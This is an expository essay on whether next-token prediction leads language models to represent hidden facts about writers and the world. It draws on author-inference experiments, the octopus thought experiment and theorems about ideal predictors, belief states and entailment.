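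Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, argues in his essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting human text can take more ability than writing it. He imagines a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the list only had to pick primes and multiply them, but a model that reads the product first has to factor it. With 300-digit primes, a model that cannot do this has a loss of nearly 1,000 bits on the first factor. Similarly, a model has to predict the results in a scientific paper that the researchers could read off their instruments. People also make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistake someone will make takes detailed knowledge of that person.

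Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking the way humans do. His argument therefore does not support the idea that a good predictor must contain something like a human mind. Several readers disputed the comparison of difficulty in their replies to the essay. More importantly for the mechanism, one objected that the title and last line are about what GPT models are, but the argument covers only their training task. This is the same unjustified step from objective to mechanism as in the inference to shallow statistics, made in the opposite direction. The list of primes shows how much the objective and the mechanism can differ, because the objective would reward a network for factoring numbers that ordinary computers cannot factor.

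*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives another example. In a transcript, a student interviews a physics professor, who thinks silently before answering. Predicting the answer involves predicting those thoughts. According to the page, a model that can predict a novel answer that well must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. The conclusion follows almost directly from the condition that the model predicts that well, but it leaves open whether any model meets that condition. Most of the words in a spoken answer are predictable from grammar, the topic and the way professors talk. A model could predict the transcript far better than an n-gram table and still miss the few words that depend on the professor's reasoning.

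### Two authors and two spellings

Knowing a hidden state, such as who wrote a text, can improve next-word prediction. For example, suppose two authors each wrote half of a collection of unsigned texts. Wherever the word "grey" or "gray" comes up, author A writes "grey" with probability 0.9 and author B with probability 0.1.

If a word has two equally common spellings, a predictor that ignores the author gives each a probability of 0.5 and loses 1 bit whenever the word appears. If each author uses one spelling nine times out of ten, a predictor given the author's identity can assign 0.9 to that author's usual spelling. It then loses 0.15 bits when the author uses that spelling and 3.32 bits otherwise, an average of 0.47 bits.

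A predictor that has to infer the author from the text starts with a loss of 1 bit. After one "grey", it assigns a probability of 0.9 to author A. It therefore gives "grey" a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 at the next instance, and its average loss falls to 0.68 bits. More instances bring its loss closer to that of a predictor that is given the author.

| Earlier instances in the text | Ignores the author | Infers the author | Knows the author |
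|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The saving from knowing the author has a name in information theory, mutual information:

$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z)$$

Here X is the next spelling and Z is the author. H(X) is the average loss of the best predictor that does not know Z, and H(X | Z) is the average loss of the best one that does. In the example, the mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If Z is instead the earlier text, the same formula gives the average reduction in loss from reading that text, which is 1 − 0.68 = 0.32 bits after a single instance. The earlier spellings are related to the next one only through the author, so reading them can reduce the average loss on that spelling by at most 0.53 bits.

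Over a text with 100 such places, a predictor that ignores the author has a loss of 100 bits, one that knows the author has a loss of 47, and one that infers the author has a loss of about 48. Inferring the author adds at most 1 bit to the loss, because the uncertainty between two equally common authors is 1 bit. In a long text, the objective therefore rewards inferring the author almost as much as knowing the author from the start.

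The best prediction in this example does not require a theory of a person, however. If "grey" has appeared d more times than "gray", the odds that A is the author are 9^d to 1, and the best prediction depends only on d. A running count of the two spellings, which nobody would call a model of a person, therefore predicts exactly as well as reasoning about authors. The objective rewards any method that tracks the author. The count does go beyond an n-gram table, since the last "grey" may be several pages back. It carries the same information as the ideal predictor's belief state, which is the probabilities it gives to A and B after reading the text so far.

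Counting each word separately is less useful when one of a writer's habits helps predict another. Someone who writes "grey" is probably not American, and so is more likely to write "lorry" and to put the day before the month in dates. A network could store a link between every two habits, but 1,000 habits make 499,500 pairs. If it instead links each habit to one running score for the writer's nationality, it needs only 1,000 links. A network with limited capacity therefore does better with a few shared variables, such as nationality, profession and mood, than with a link for every pair of habits. Such scores are compatible with the view that language models are collections of heuristics, and rule out only the claim that the network has no representation at all of what produced the text.

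### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) tests the argument on a network small enough to inspect. Andreas claims that language models, while predicting the next word, sometimes infer approximate representations of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect what the models write next. For example, to plausibly continue a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a predictor needs some model of what else a person with this belief would think, although the belief is false and presumably rare in the training text.

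In Andreas's experiment, an imaginary encyclopedia has three kinds of author. Some believe one set of statements, some believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both sets, even where the statements contradict each other. Each article lists ten statements that its single author believes. Andreas trained a small network, of an older type than the Transformer, on 10,000 articles without author labels. He then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the kind of author from the network's internal activations. After the fifth token of an article, the probe was 98% accurate.

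If the two sets are equally large and share no statements, an author who believes everything will still draw the first five statements from a single set one time in sixteen. In those cases even an ideal reader would mistake the author for one who believes only that set, so its accuracy would also be about 98%. The network seems to have extracted nearly all the available information.

Andreas also set the network's starting state to the average state for articles by the first kind of author, and it then produced statements from that author's set 89% of the time. This matters more than the probe's accuracy because it shows that the network uses the information it contains. Still, a tally of statements from each set would be enough for this task, just as a tally of spellings was enough for the two authors. Andreas acknowledges that real people's beliefs are too complicated to list as statements.

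Sutskever credits a 2017 result with shaping OpenAI's thinking. Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without showing it the star ratings. A single unit came to track whether a review was favourable, and it predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Fixing the unit at its highest or lowest value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews. A reviewer's opinion affects the choice of words in nearly every sentence, so representing it lowers the loss throughout a review, which makes it one of the most useful facts about a writer for such a network to learn.

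### What language models can infer about writers

Experiments on large language models test how far this extends to real people. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, and labelled them by hand for eight attributes, including location, age, occupation and income. They then asked nine language models to guess these attributes from each person's comments. On the 1,066 labels of which the annotators were reasonably certain, GPT-4's first guess was correct 85.5% of the time. Meta's Llama 2 scored 51% with 7 billion weights and 66% with 70 billion. In one invented example, someone complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make this manoeuvre.

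The annotators inferred their labels mostly from the same comments, so the scores measure agreement with careful human readers rather than with the facts. GPT-4's 97.8% on sex is also less impressive than it looks, because always guessing the more common sex would be right at least half the time. Its 86% on location is more impressive, because the model could name any place. When Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to remove places, dates, organisations and other direct clues from the comments, the figure fell to 55%. Much of what remained must have come from indirect clues such as dialect and local detail. Using those clues takes knowledge of the world, but a single association between "hook turn" and "Melbourne" is enough for the invented comment. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that such models carry no information about writers than against the claim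 that they rely on heuristics.

Later work has tried to get more reliable labels. *SPARC* (2026) describes SynthPAI, a public collection of more than 7,800 comments written by language models with invented profiles. The labels are more reliable because each profile exists before its comments do, although language models may express a person's age or job in stereotyped ways that other language models find easy to recognise. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) uses human texts whose writers' ages were on record, and reports that six leading models misjudged age and were poorly calibrated about their own accuracy. The study has only three texts, too few to estimate how often this happens. It also cites a 2025 audit by Wyss and Overdorf of systems that attribute social-media posts to authors. When the true author was missing from the list of candidates, the systems tended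 to choose someone from the same demographic group, as we would expect if they track broad traits instead of individuals.

The newest models can often name the individual writer. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. The largest set contained 15,136 anonymous reviews by 3,342 reviewers for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference that never made the reviews or the reviewers' names public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55.4% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 48.8%, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for 22.3%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose weights are public, for 5.4%. Picking a reviewer at random would be right about 0.03% of the time.

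The models cannot have memorised unpublished reviews, but they could rely on topic as well as style, since reviewers often raise the same concerns as in their own papers. Desai and colleagues found that clues in the content survive when another model rewrites a text. Topic also seems to matter on Reddit, where Fable 5.2 named the account behind 79% of recent comments in a forum on the programming language C++ but only 13% in one on anthropology. The researchers suggest that developers may include more programming forums in their training data.

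How much a model had probably read of a person's work made the largest difference. Before testing, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only each writer's name and asked how well it knew them. It later named the writer of 92% of the stories by people it had rated as well known to it, 20% of those by people it had rated as moderately familiar, and none of the 91 stories by people it did not know. The model can only have learned names from earlier text, so it could fail to name an unfamiliar writer and still infer that person's nationality or profession, as in the Reddit experiment.

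All these models had been post-trained and were asked an explicit question, and Desai and colleagues let them reason before answering. The results show that the models can extract information about writers, but not that they use it at every next-token prediction. The review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a method closer to next-token prediction, which uses a language model to estimate the probability that a disputed text and a candidate's known writing have the same author. With Llama 3 70B choosing among ten candidates, given one writing sample from each, the method was about 85% accurate on film reviews and blogs, compared with 10% for guessing.

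A model that can recognise a writer may still be unable to write like them. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) reports that language models still struggle to imitate the implicit styles of everyday authors. A model needs only a few distinctive habits to recognise someone, but to predict that person's text word by word, it needs the probabilities of all their habits.

### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make the main objection to the idea that a system can learn about the world from text alone. They imagine two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns and eventually learns to predict how one islander will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and answers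 in that islander's place. It manages small talk, but when the other islander reports that an angry bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it cannot give useful advice because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between linguistic expressions and the intentions people use them to communicate. They conclude that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning. In their thought experiment, an octopus that intercepts messages on an undersea cable could not pick out a coconut if it saw one, however often it had encountered the word.

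Failing to recognise a coconut does not increase prediction loss, because the predictor only has to assign probabilities to what people write about coconuts. The objection may well be right about the link between words and objects without settling whether the network tracks the hidden states that affect the text. Failing to help with the bear does increase the loss, because the other islander would have sent useful advice and the octopus did not predict it. The octopus therefore predicts poorly where it lacks knowledge of the world. The example supports Sutskever's claim that good prediction requires such knowledge, and conflicts with his view only on whether text can supply it.

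What a model can learn from text depends partly on how much text there is and what it describes. Two islanders may never have mentioned bears, but a large collection of web pages contains accounts of animal attacks and instructions for making spears. Bender and Koller gave the islander's plea for help to GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, and its continuations were unhelpful. This showed a weakness of GPT-2, but not a limit on what any model could learn from text.

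Sutskever told Huang that models trained on text alone can report that red is more like orange than like blue, although they have never seen a colour. He estimated that people hear about a billion words in a lifetime, whereas a network can learn from trillions, so it can accumulate visual facts even though they reach text slowly. He therefore treats the difference between learning from sight and learning from text as one of degree. His example shows only that a model can learn how colours relate to one another, which next-token prediction rewards, without connecting the word "red" to the sight of it.

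Andreas accepts much of the objection. He writes that his encyclopedia network has no intention to communicate, because it does not even keep a coherent set of beliefs from one article to the next. But each article in its training text had an author with beliefs, and the text was evidence about those beliefs. In his view, a network can model other people's intentions without having any of its own.

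In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill instead reject Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, arguing that much of a word's meaning lies in how the concept relates to other concepts, which text can convey. Step 3 does not depend on which definition is right, because a network could represent a writer's nationality, mood and purpose without having the link to the world that Bender and Koller require.

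### Rewards that training may not collect

As with rare multiplications, the reward for tracking a hidden state depends on how often it affects the text. A detective novel of 100,000 words has roughly 130,000 tokens, so knowing the culprit when predicting the last page would lower the average loss on the book by about 0.00002 bits. If an obscure blogger wrote 5,000 tokens of the training text, and recognising their style would save 0.1 bits on each, the total saving would be 500 bits. In a collection of 3.6 trillion tokens, as large as PaLM 2's, a regularity that saves a thousandth of a bit per token would save 3.6 billion bits, about seven million times as much.

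Traits that many writers share, such as nationality, profession and attitude, affect a large share of documents, so tracking them lowers the training loss much more than recognising the blogger does. This fits the experiments, in which models guess where an unknown person lives but can name only people whose writing they have probably seen often. It also fits the better results of the larger Llama 2 model, since a model with more weights can store more details that each improve prediction only slightly.

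Finite data limits what even an unlimited network could learn. If a blogger uses a phrase only three times in the training data, no training method can determine whether its underlying probability is 0.9 or 0.7. Learning hidden variables without labels is also difficult in itself. Andreas notes that researchers spent decades trying to derive grammar from plain text, and that their programs often learned the wrong structure.

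A simple tracker can also leave little reward for learning a better one. In the spelling example, after three instances the running count's loss is within 0.06 bits per place of the loss of the predictor given the author, so replacing the count with a detailed model of the author would reduce the loss by almost nothing. Similarly, networks have learned to predict some simulated systems accurately without learning the rule that governs them.

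Andreas opens with a passage from a 2022 version of GPT-3. The narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, then says she always made it for them when they were a child. The topic, the grief and the narrator's voice stay consistent from one sentence to the next. A reader notices the contradiction only by keeping track of what has happened in the narrator's life.

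## What can be proved about an ideal next-token predictor

How much of this reward a network gets depends on its size, data and training. Mathematicians can ignore these factors and ask what must be true of a predictor with the lowest possible loss. Although their theorems do not describe any particular chatbot, they test the strongest version of the inference, that even an ideal predictor would need only shallow statistics.

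### The lowest reachable loss

Even a perfect predictor has some loss, because nobody can always tell which word a writer will choose. To measure this unavoidable part, the theory treats texts as random draws from a source, which produces each possible text x with a fixed probability p(x). A model gives the same text a probability q(x), the product of its next-token probabilities. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, state the relation between the two as a lemma. For texts of n tokens and a loss of L per token,

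$$n\,L(q) = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here H(p) is the entropy of the source, the average of −log₂ p(x) over the texts it produces, and D(p‖q) is the divergence between source and model, the average of log₂ (p(x)/q(x)) over the same texts. The lemma follows from writing −log₂ q(x) as −log₂ p(x) + log₂ (p(x)/q(x)) and averaging both sides. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the model gives every text the same probability as the source does. The entropy is therefore the lowest reachable loss, and the divergence is the amount by which the model's loss exceeds it.

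Author A writes "grey" nine times in ten, so the entropy of that choice is 0.47 bits, and even a predictor given the author has this much loss. A model that gives "grey" a probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.64 bits, which is 0.17 bits above the entropy.

Every ideal predictor therefore computes the same function on the texts a source can produce, which is the source's own probabilities. An n-gram model can compute that function only if tokens more than n−1 places back do not affect the probabilities of the next token. In human writing they do, so no n-gram model is an ideal predictor of it. This refutes the strongest version of the inference, taken literally, but shows little about predictors that are merely good. The divergence is an average weighted by how often each text occurs, so a large error on a rare text adds almost nothing to it, and predictions on texts the source never produces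 do not affect it.

### Belief states

For a source with hidden states, theory also specifies what an ideal predictor has to work out. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use a hidden Markov model, a process that at each step emits a token and moves to a new hidden state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. For each token x, a table T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of emitting x and moving from any one state to any other. A reader who knows these tables but cannot see the state holds a belief state η, a list of the probabilities of the hidden states. After reading x, the new belief state is

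$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\,\mathbf{1}}$$

For each new state, the numerator sums over the old states the probability of being in the old state times the probability of emitting x and moving from it to the new one. The denominator, where **1** is a column of ones, is the total probability of x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In the example of the two authors, the belief state was a single number, the probability that author A was writing.

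One of Shai and colleagues' examples is a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its three hidden states are "0 is due", "1 is due" and "a random bit is due". A reader who joins at an unknown point initially assigns each state a probability of 1/3.

Suppose the first token is 0. Either 0 was due, which had probability 1/3, or a random bit was due and happened to be 0, which had probability 1/6. The reader therefore assigns probability 2/3 to 1 being due next and 1/3 to 0 being due next. If the second token is 1, the reader knows that 1 was due and that a random bit comes next.

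Now suppose the tokens come in the other order, 1 and then 0. After the 1, the reader gives probability 2/3 to a random bit being due and 1/3 to a 0 being due. A random bit is 0 half the time, so when a 0 follows, the two explanations for it each have probability 1/3. If the 0 was the random bit, another 0 is due, and otherwise a 1 is due, so the reader now gives each of these probability 1/2.

| Text so far | 0 is due | 1 is due | Random bit is due | Probability that the next token is 0 | Probability that the token after it is 0 |
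|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

All three belief states give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the one after it. A predictor that treated them as the same would predict the next token equally well but do worse later. A recurrent network, for example, reads one token at a time and carries forward only a summary of what it has read. If its summary after "01" is the same as at the start, its next prediction is still the best possible. The token after that is certain to be 0, but the network gives 0 a probability of only 1/3 if the random bit was 0, or 2/3 if it was 1. Its average loss on that token is 1.08 bits, while an ideal predictor's is zero. By the time the network has found its place in the cycle again, it has lost 1.58 bits more than an ideal predictor,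 which is log₂ 3, the uncertainty between three equally likely states.

For recurrent networks, Shai and colleagues cite a 2001 theorem by Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield, which implies that a network with the lowest possible next-token loss must keep all information from the past that helps predict any part of the future. They call the implication for Transformers "much less obvious". A Transformer can look back at the original tokens from every later position, so it need not represent at the second token that a random bit is due, and could compute this at the third instead. The loss at the second position would be the same either way. Even if a Transformer computes the belief state at the second token, it can discard it before its last layer, which needs only the 50% prediction. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained Transformers keep such distinctions.

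The theory also makes precise Yudkowsky's point that predicting a text can take more than producing it. The 0-1-random process needs three states to generate its output, but a reader passes through up to seven belief states while working out which state the process is in. Another of Shai and colleagues' processes emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has five hidden states and 36 belief states.

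These results don't require a belief state to be complicated. Any three consecutive tokens of the 0-1-random process reveal its position in the cycle, so a table with thirteen entries, one for each possible text of up to three tokens, predicts it perfectly. In the process with the matching third bit, a run of zeros of any length is consistent with every position in the cycle, so no n-gram table predicts it perfectly. How far an ideal predictor has to go beyond counting short strings depends on the source, as it did for multiplication and for the two spellings.

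Shai and colleagues point out that any source of token sequences, including human writing, can be described as a hidden Markov model if the model may have infinitely many states. This makes the theory general, but it also weakens the link between hidden states and the world, because infinitely many such models can produce the same sequences. The theory guarantees that an ideal predictor sorts pasts by the futures they lead to. The predictor doesn't need to distinguish two situations that would lead to the same text with the same probabilities forever after, but it must at some point distinguish situations that would not, which include many of those people write about.

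### Entailment

Bender and Koller claimed that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) respond in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* with a theorem about one part of meaning, entailment. They follow a convention in linguistics and define the meaning of a sentence as the set of possible situations in which it is true. If John could have up to three cats, "John has at least two cats" is true when he has two or three. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true, so "at least two cats" entails "at least one cat", but not the reverse.

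Their simplest case is a speaker who picks at random among the true sentences and sometimes stops. Suppose zero, one, two and three cats are equally likely, and the only sentences are "at least one" and "at least two". The texts "at least two, at least one" and "at least two, at least two" then both have a probability of 0.056. The speaker is as likely to add the entailed sentence as to repeat the first, because whenever "at least two" is true, "at least one" is too. "At least one, at least two" also has a probability of 0.056, but "at least one, at least one" has 0.118, because a speaker who knows of only one cat can also produce it. An ideal predictor gives all these texts their correct probabilities, so one can infer the entailment from its predictions without knowing what the sentences mean.

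Real speakers do not pick true sentences at random. The main theorem assumes what Merrill and colleagues call Gricean speakers, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who choose sentences that tell the listener something new and take little effort to say. Such a speaker gains nothing by adding a sentence the listener can already infer. The 2024 study described below gives the example "I have two cats". A speaker is unlikely to follow this with "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or "I have a cat", which is redundant, but might well say "One is orange".

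For such speakers, sentence x entails sentence y if and only if

$$\frac{p(x,\,y)}{p(x,\,\text{end})} = \frac{p(y,\,y)}{p(y,\,\text{end})}$$

where "end" means that the text stops. The left side compares how often a speaker who has said x goes on to say y with how often that speaker stops. The right side makes the same comparison for a speaker who has just said y and says it again. Repeating a sentence conveys nothing, so the right side measures how reluctant speakers are to say y when it is useless. If the two sides match, y is equally useless after x.

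Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "I have two cats" a speaker stops with probability 0.1 and says "I have a cat" with probability 0.0001. The ratio of the second probability to the first is 0.001. If a speaker who has said "I have a cat" stops with probability 0.2 and repeats it with probability 0.0002, the ratio is also 0.001, so by this test "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". If "One is orange" follows "I have two cats" with probability 0.02, the ratio is 0.2. This is far above the ratio for repeating "One is orange", so by this test "I have two cats" does not entail "One is orange".

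The authors later corrected the "if" half of the theorem, because the two sides can also be equal when a sentence nearly contradicts x and so is rarely consistent with it. More generally, they prove that for almost any kind of speaker, the probabilities determine the meaning relations if a difference in what sentences mean always changes the probability of some text. The proof gives no procedure for finding these relations, and there may be none that a computer could carry out.

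The theorem concerns an ideal predictor, and the test depends on repeated sentences, which are so rare that they barely affect the loss. If a repeated pair opens one text in a billion and a model underestimates its probability by a factor of ten, the average loss per text rises by about two billionths of a bit. Merrill and colleagues therefore doubted that ordinary training would make the test work on natural language. Counting sentences directly would also be impractical. They estimate that reliable counts for four-word sentences take about 10 billion training sentences, roughly as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3. Each extra word multiplies the requirement by about 21, so ten-word sentences would take some ten million times as much text as GPT-3 had.

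The test worked on an artificial language with three possible situations and seven sentences, using up to ten million texts from simulated Gricean speakers. The predictor was only a 3-gram model, but its probabilities separated entailed pairs from the others better than raw counts of whole texts did. The theorem refutes the claim that text cannot carry information about entailment, but in a language this small, a table of short strings can hold that information.

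Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, then applied the test to real language models, from GPT-2 to Meta's Llama 2, using collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. On four broad collections, the test score separated entailed pairs from others better than chance and better than a baseline that used only sentence length. The separation was clearer for models with a lower prediction loss, and it improved during training in snapshots of one model, Pythia-12b. The theorem predicts that an entailed sentence should be an unusually improbable continuation, but in the models it was a more probable one. The predicted direction worked better only on a few artificial sets, mainly those about "and" and "or".

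To find out why, they looked for redundancy in what people write. They took runs of six sentences from books, Wikipedia, news, restaurant reviews and an online question forum, then used two trained classifiers and manual checks to find cases where the first five sentences entailed the sixth. Between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences were entailed in this way, depending on the source. They roughly estimated that Gricean speakers would produce fewer than one such sentence in 100,000. Of the examples they examined, 44% were repetition, such as a reviewer insisting that the fruit in his beer was a lemon and not an orange, and 36% were summaries or conclusions, such as a reviewer calling the oysters disappointing after a long complaint that had already made this clear.

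The theorem is valid, but it assumes something about speakers that isn't true of the people who wrote the training text, so we can't use its formula to infer what models learned from that text. Merrill and colleagues tried two repairs. The first assumes that speakers repeat themselves in case the listener missed something. It predicts that a modified test should work in the original direction, but the test didn't. The second assumes that a good explanation makes its conclusion easier to state, which would favour entailed endings. This could reverse the sign, but it does not yet explain why "and" and "or" behave differently. Merrill and colleagues also acknowledge that the reversal could come from errors in the models, since Transformers tend to copy earlier text and may assign too much probability to repeated sentences.

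The results do show that the models' probabilities carry some information about entailment. This is weaker support for the theory than a successful prediction would have been, because the researchers learned which direction to use from the labelled answers. The reversed direction also has a simpler explanation. An entailed sentence often reuses words from the sentence that entails it, so any predictor that favours recently used words will assign it a higher probability. Controlling for length does not rule this out. The theory's original prediction, which failed, would have been harder to reproduce with shallow statistics.

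### Longer stretches of text

An ideal next-token predictor gives exact probabilities for whole texts, because its exact next-token probabilities multiply to the probability of the text. It is therefore not limited to looking one step ahead, which is a common reason people give for thinking next-token prediction is shallow. The theorem in Cao and Vempala's paper extends this result to some predictors that are not ideal.

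A distinguisher is a program that reads the beginning of a document and the k tokens that follow, and outputs yes or no. It might check whether the k tokens are grammatical, or whether a step in a calculation is correct. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs yes on a model's continuations and how often it does so on the real ones, averaged over positions in real documents. A distinguisher that reads four or more tokens can easily distinguish the output of a 3-gram model from grammatical English. The theorem is about when no program can distinguish a model's continuations from real ones in this way.

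The procedure chooses a network size at random from a suitable range, finds the network of that size with the lowest next-token loss, and does the same for a slightly larger size. If the larger network's loss is lower by less than ε²/4k per token, the procedure keeps the smaller network. Otherwise it goes on to larger sizes. With probability at least 0.9, two sizes are enough. No distinguisher up to a chosen size and running time then has an advantage of more than ε over any window of k tokens. The required network size grows polynomially in k, 1/ε and the size of the distinguishers, and does not depend on document length.

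Any distinguisher with an advantage of α can be used to improve the model, by lowering the probability of the continuations it picks out and raising the others to compensate. The improved model is only modestly larger, and its loss is lower by at least α²/4k per token, which is 0.0004 bits for windows of k = 10 tokens and α = 0.1. So if no modestly larger network has a noticeably lower loss, we know without searching that no such distinguisher exists. Since the loss can't fall below zero, only a limited number of steps up in size can reduce it by that much, and a size chosen at random from a long enough list will probably avoid them.

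Cao and Vempala compare this with a 1982 result by Andrew Yao that is a foundation of modern cryptography. Yao proved that if some efficient test can tell sequences of bits from truly random ones, then an efficient program can predict their next bit better than by guessing. A sequence therefore passes every efficient test of randomness if no efficient program can predict its next bit better than by guessing. Cao and Vempala replace random bits with the training texts, and success at guessing a bit with the next-token loss. In both results, a flaw that can be detected only over a long stretch implies that the step-by-step predictions could have been better.

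The assumptions are strong:

- The networks are recurrent ones whose units can also multiply and divide, not Transformers.
- The training has to find the lowest loss that a network of the given size can reach. Ordinary training adjusts the weights step by step and offers no such guarantee.
- The loss is the average over the source itself. How much text it would take to get close to that average from a finite sample is a question the paper leaves open.
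- The advantage is an average over documents, so a model can fail badly on an uncommon kind of document and still meet the condition.
- The running time allowed to the network can be exponentially long. For windows of ten tokens from a two-token vocabulary and an advantage of 0.1, the bound involves 10,240 raised to a power proportional to 1,000.

The last of these is more than a loose estimate. As far as anyone knows, a network would have to run for an enormous time to match texts like Yudkowsky's list of products and their prime factors. A real language model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so the theorem guarantees nothing about its predictions on such texts. The theorem does refute the argument that the form of a one-token objective prevents it from rewarding coherence over longer stretches.

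### Whether a token predictor discards everything else

*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that successful pretraining yields a representation of the text so far that is sufficient for predicting the next token and carries as little information as possible about anything else, including what sentences mean. In this account, the model can treat two texts as equivalent only if it gives them similar probabilities for the next token, and meaning enters later, when people label or rank whole sentences in post-training.

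An ideal predictor is "sufficient", since anything less would raise the loss, but it does not follow that it is "minimally informative", because the loss does not reward discarding information. For minimality, Soatto and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Alessandro Achille and Soatto, and mention that developers also apply regularisers, which penalise needless complexity. Such penalties might lead a network to learn minimal representations, but how strong this effect is remains an empirical question.

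The 0-1-random process shows that the claim could be true of a Transformer's last layer without being true of the whole network. The starting belief and the beliefs after "10" and "01" all give the next token the same probabilities, so a representation that kept only what is needed to predict the next token would merge them. In a recurrent network, merging them can increase the loss by up to 1.58 bits shortly afterwards. A Transformer can merge them in its last layer at that position, provided that its earlier layers or the tokens themselves still supply the difference later.

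Their argument about sentences also assumes that no text follows a sentence. They write that a pretrained model has no meaning to find because "there are no tokens to predict beyond EOS", their marker for the end of a sentence. In most pretraining text another sentence follows, and its probability depends on what the last one meant. The entailment theorem gives a formula for this dependence, and the result in real models, though reversed, still shows that the dependence exists.

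Soatto and colleagues tested the claim by asking three pretrained models which of two replies people had preferred, using six datasets of human preferences. The largest version of GPT-2 did no better than always giving the same answer on five datasets, and only marginally better on the sixth. Meta's LLaMA-7B beat that baseline on five. On a dataset about helpfulness it scored 61%, against 50% for the baseline and 71% for a model trained for the task. Soatto and colleagues read the results as mostly random, with some signs that larger models can infer the task. There should have been no such signs if the models' representations held information only about the next token. Poor scores would not have settled the matter either, because a model could represent what two replies mean without being able to report, from two examples, which one people liked.

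### One function, many mechanisms

These theorems all concern the probabilities a predictor assigns, not how it computes them. For the 0-1-random process, a table with thirteen entries would make the same predictions as a network that updates a belief state. Shai and colleagues mention a Transformer with hand-chosen weights that perfectly predicts the process with the matching third bit, although the belief states do not appear inside it in the straightforward form that they look for. In the proof of the long-range theorem, the improved network runs through every possible continuation of k tokens and applies the distinguisher to each. This is enough for the proof, although it involves no understanding of grammar or arithmetic.

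A network's design can rule out the mechanism the theory suggests. The belief update is recursive, with each belief state computed from the one before, whereas a Transformer layer combines contributions from all earlier tokens in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) show in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* that a single layer can start from the average belief and add a separate correction for each earlier token, as if the tokens were independent.

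For the 0-1-random process, this sum is exactly right after "01", where it gives "a random bit is due" a probability of 1. After "10" it gives 2/3 to "0 is due", 2/3 to "1 is due" and −1/3 to "a random bit is due". These values cannot be probabilities, but they still yield the correct 50% for each possible next token. After "00" the next token must be 1, but the sum gives it a probability of only 0.83. In small Transformers trained on a different process, Piotrowski and colleagues found this kind of sum at an intermediate stage, and a later stage turned it into something close to the true belief state. A network's architecture affects how it approximates the ideal function and how closely, but not the function itself.

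Real models are also not ideal, and nobody knows by how much, because a model's loss is the sum of the entropy of human writing and the model's divergence from that writing, and only the sum is known. Even a small divergence, or excess loss, can matter. Cao and Vempala show that, for a model of any design, no distinguisher's advantage over k tokens can exceed the square root of kδ/2, where δ is the excess loss per token, measured with natural logarithms. For this bound to guarantee an advantage below 0.1 over ten tokens, the excess must be under 0.003 bits per token. With an excess of 0.14 bits, the bound is only 0.71, which does not rule out a simple test that catches most of what the model writes.

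## Small networks trained on board games and hidden processes

A theorem about ideal predictors cannot show what an actual network learns in training. Researchers can examine a network trained on web text, but nobody knows the correct hidden state at each word to compare its activations with. Some researchers therefore train small networks on sequences from a source they control. They know the hidden state after every token, but the network receives only the tokens and the prediction loss. If the trained network represents the hidden state and an untrained copy does not, training on next-token prediction must be responsible.

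### Othello from lists of moves

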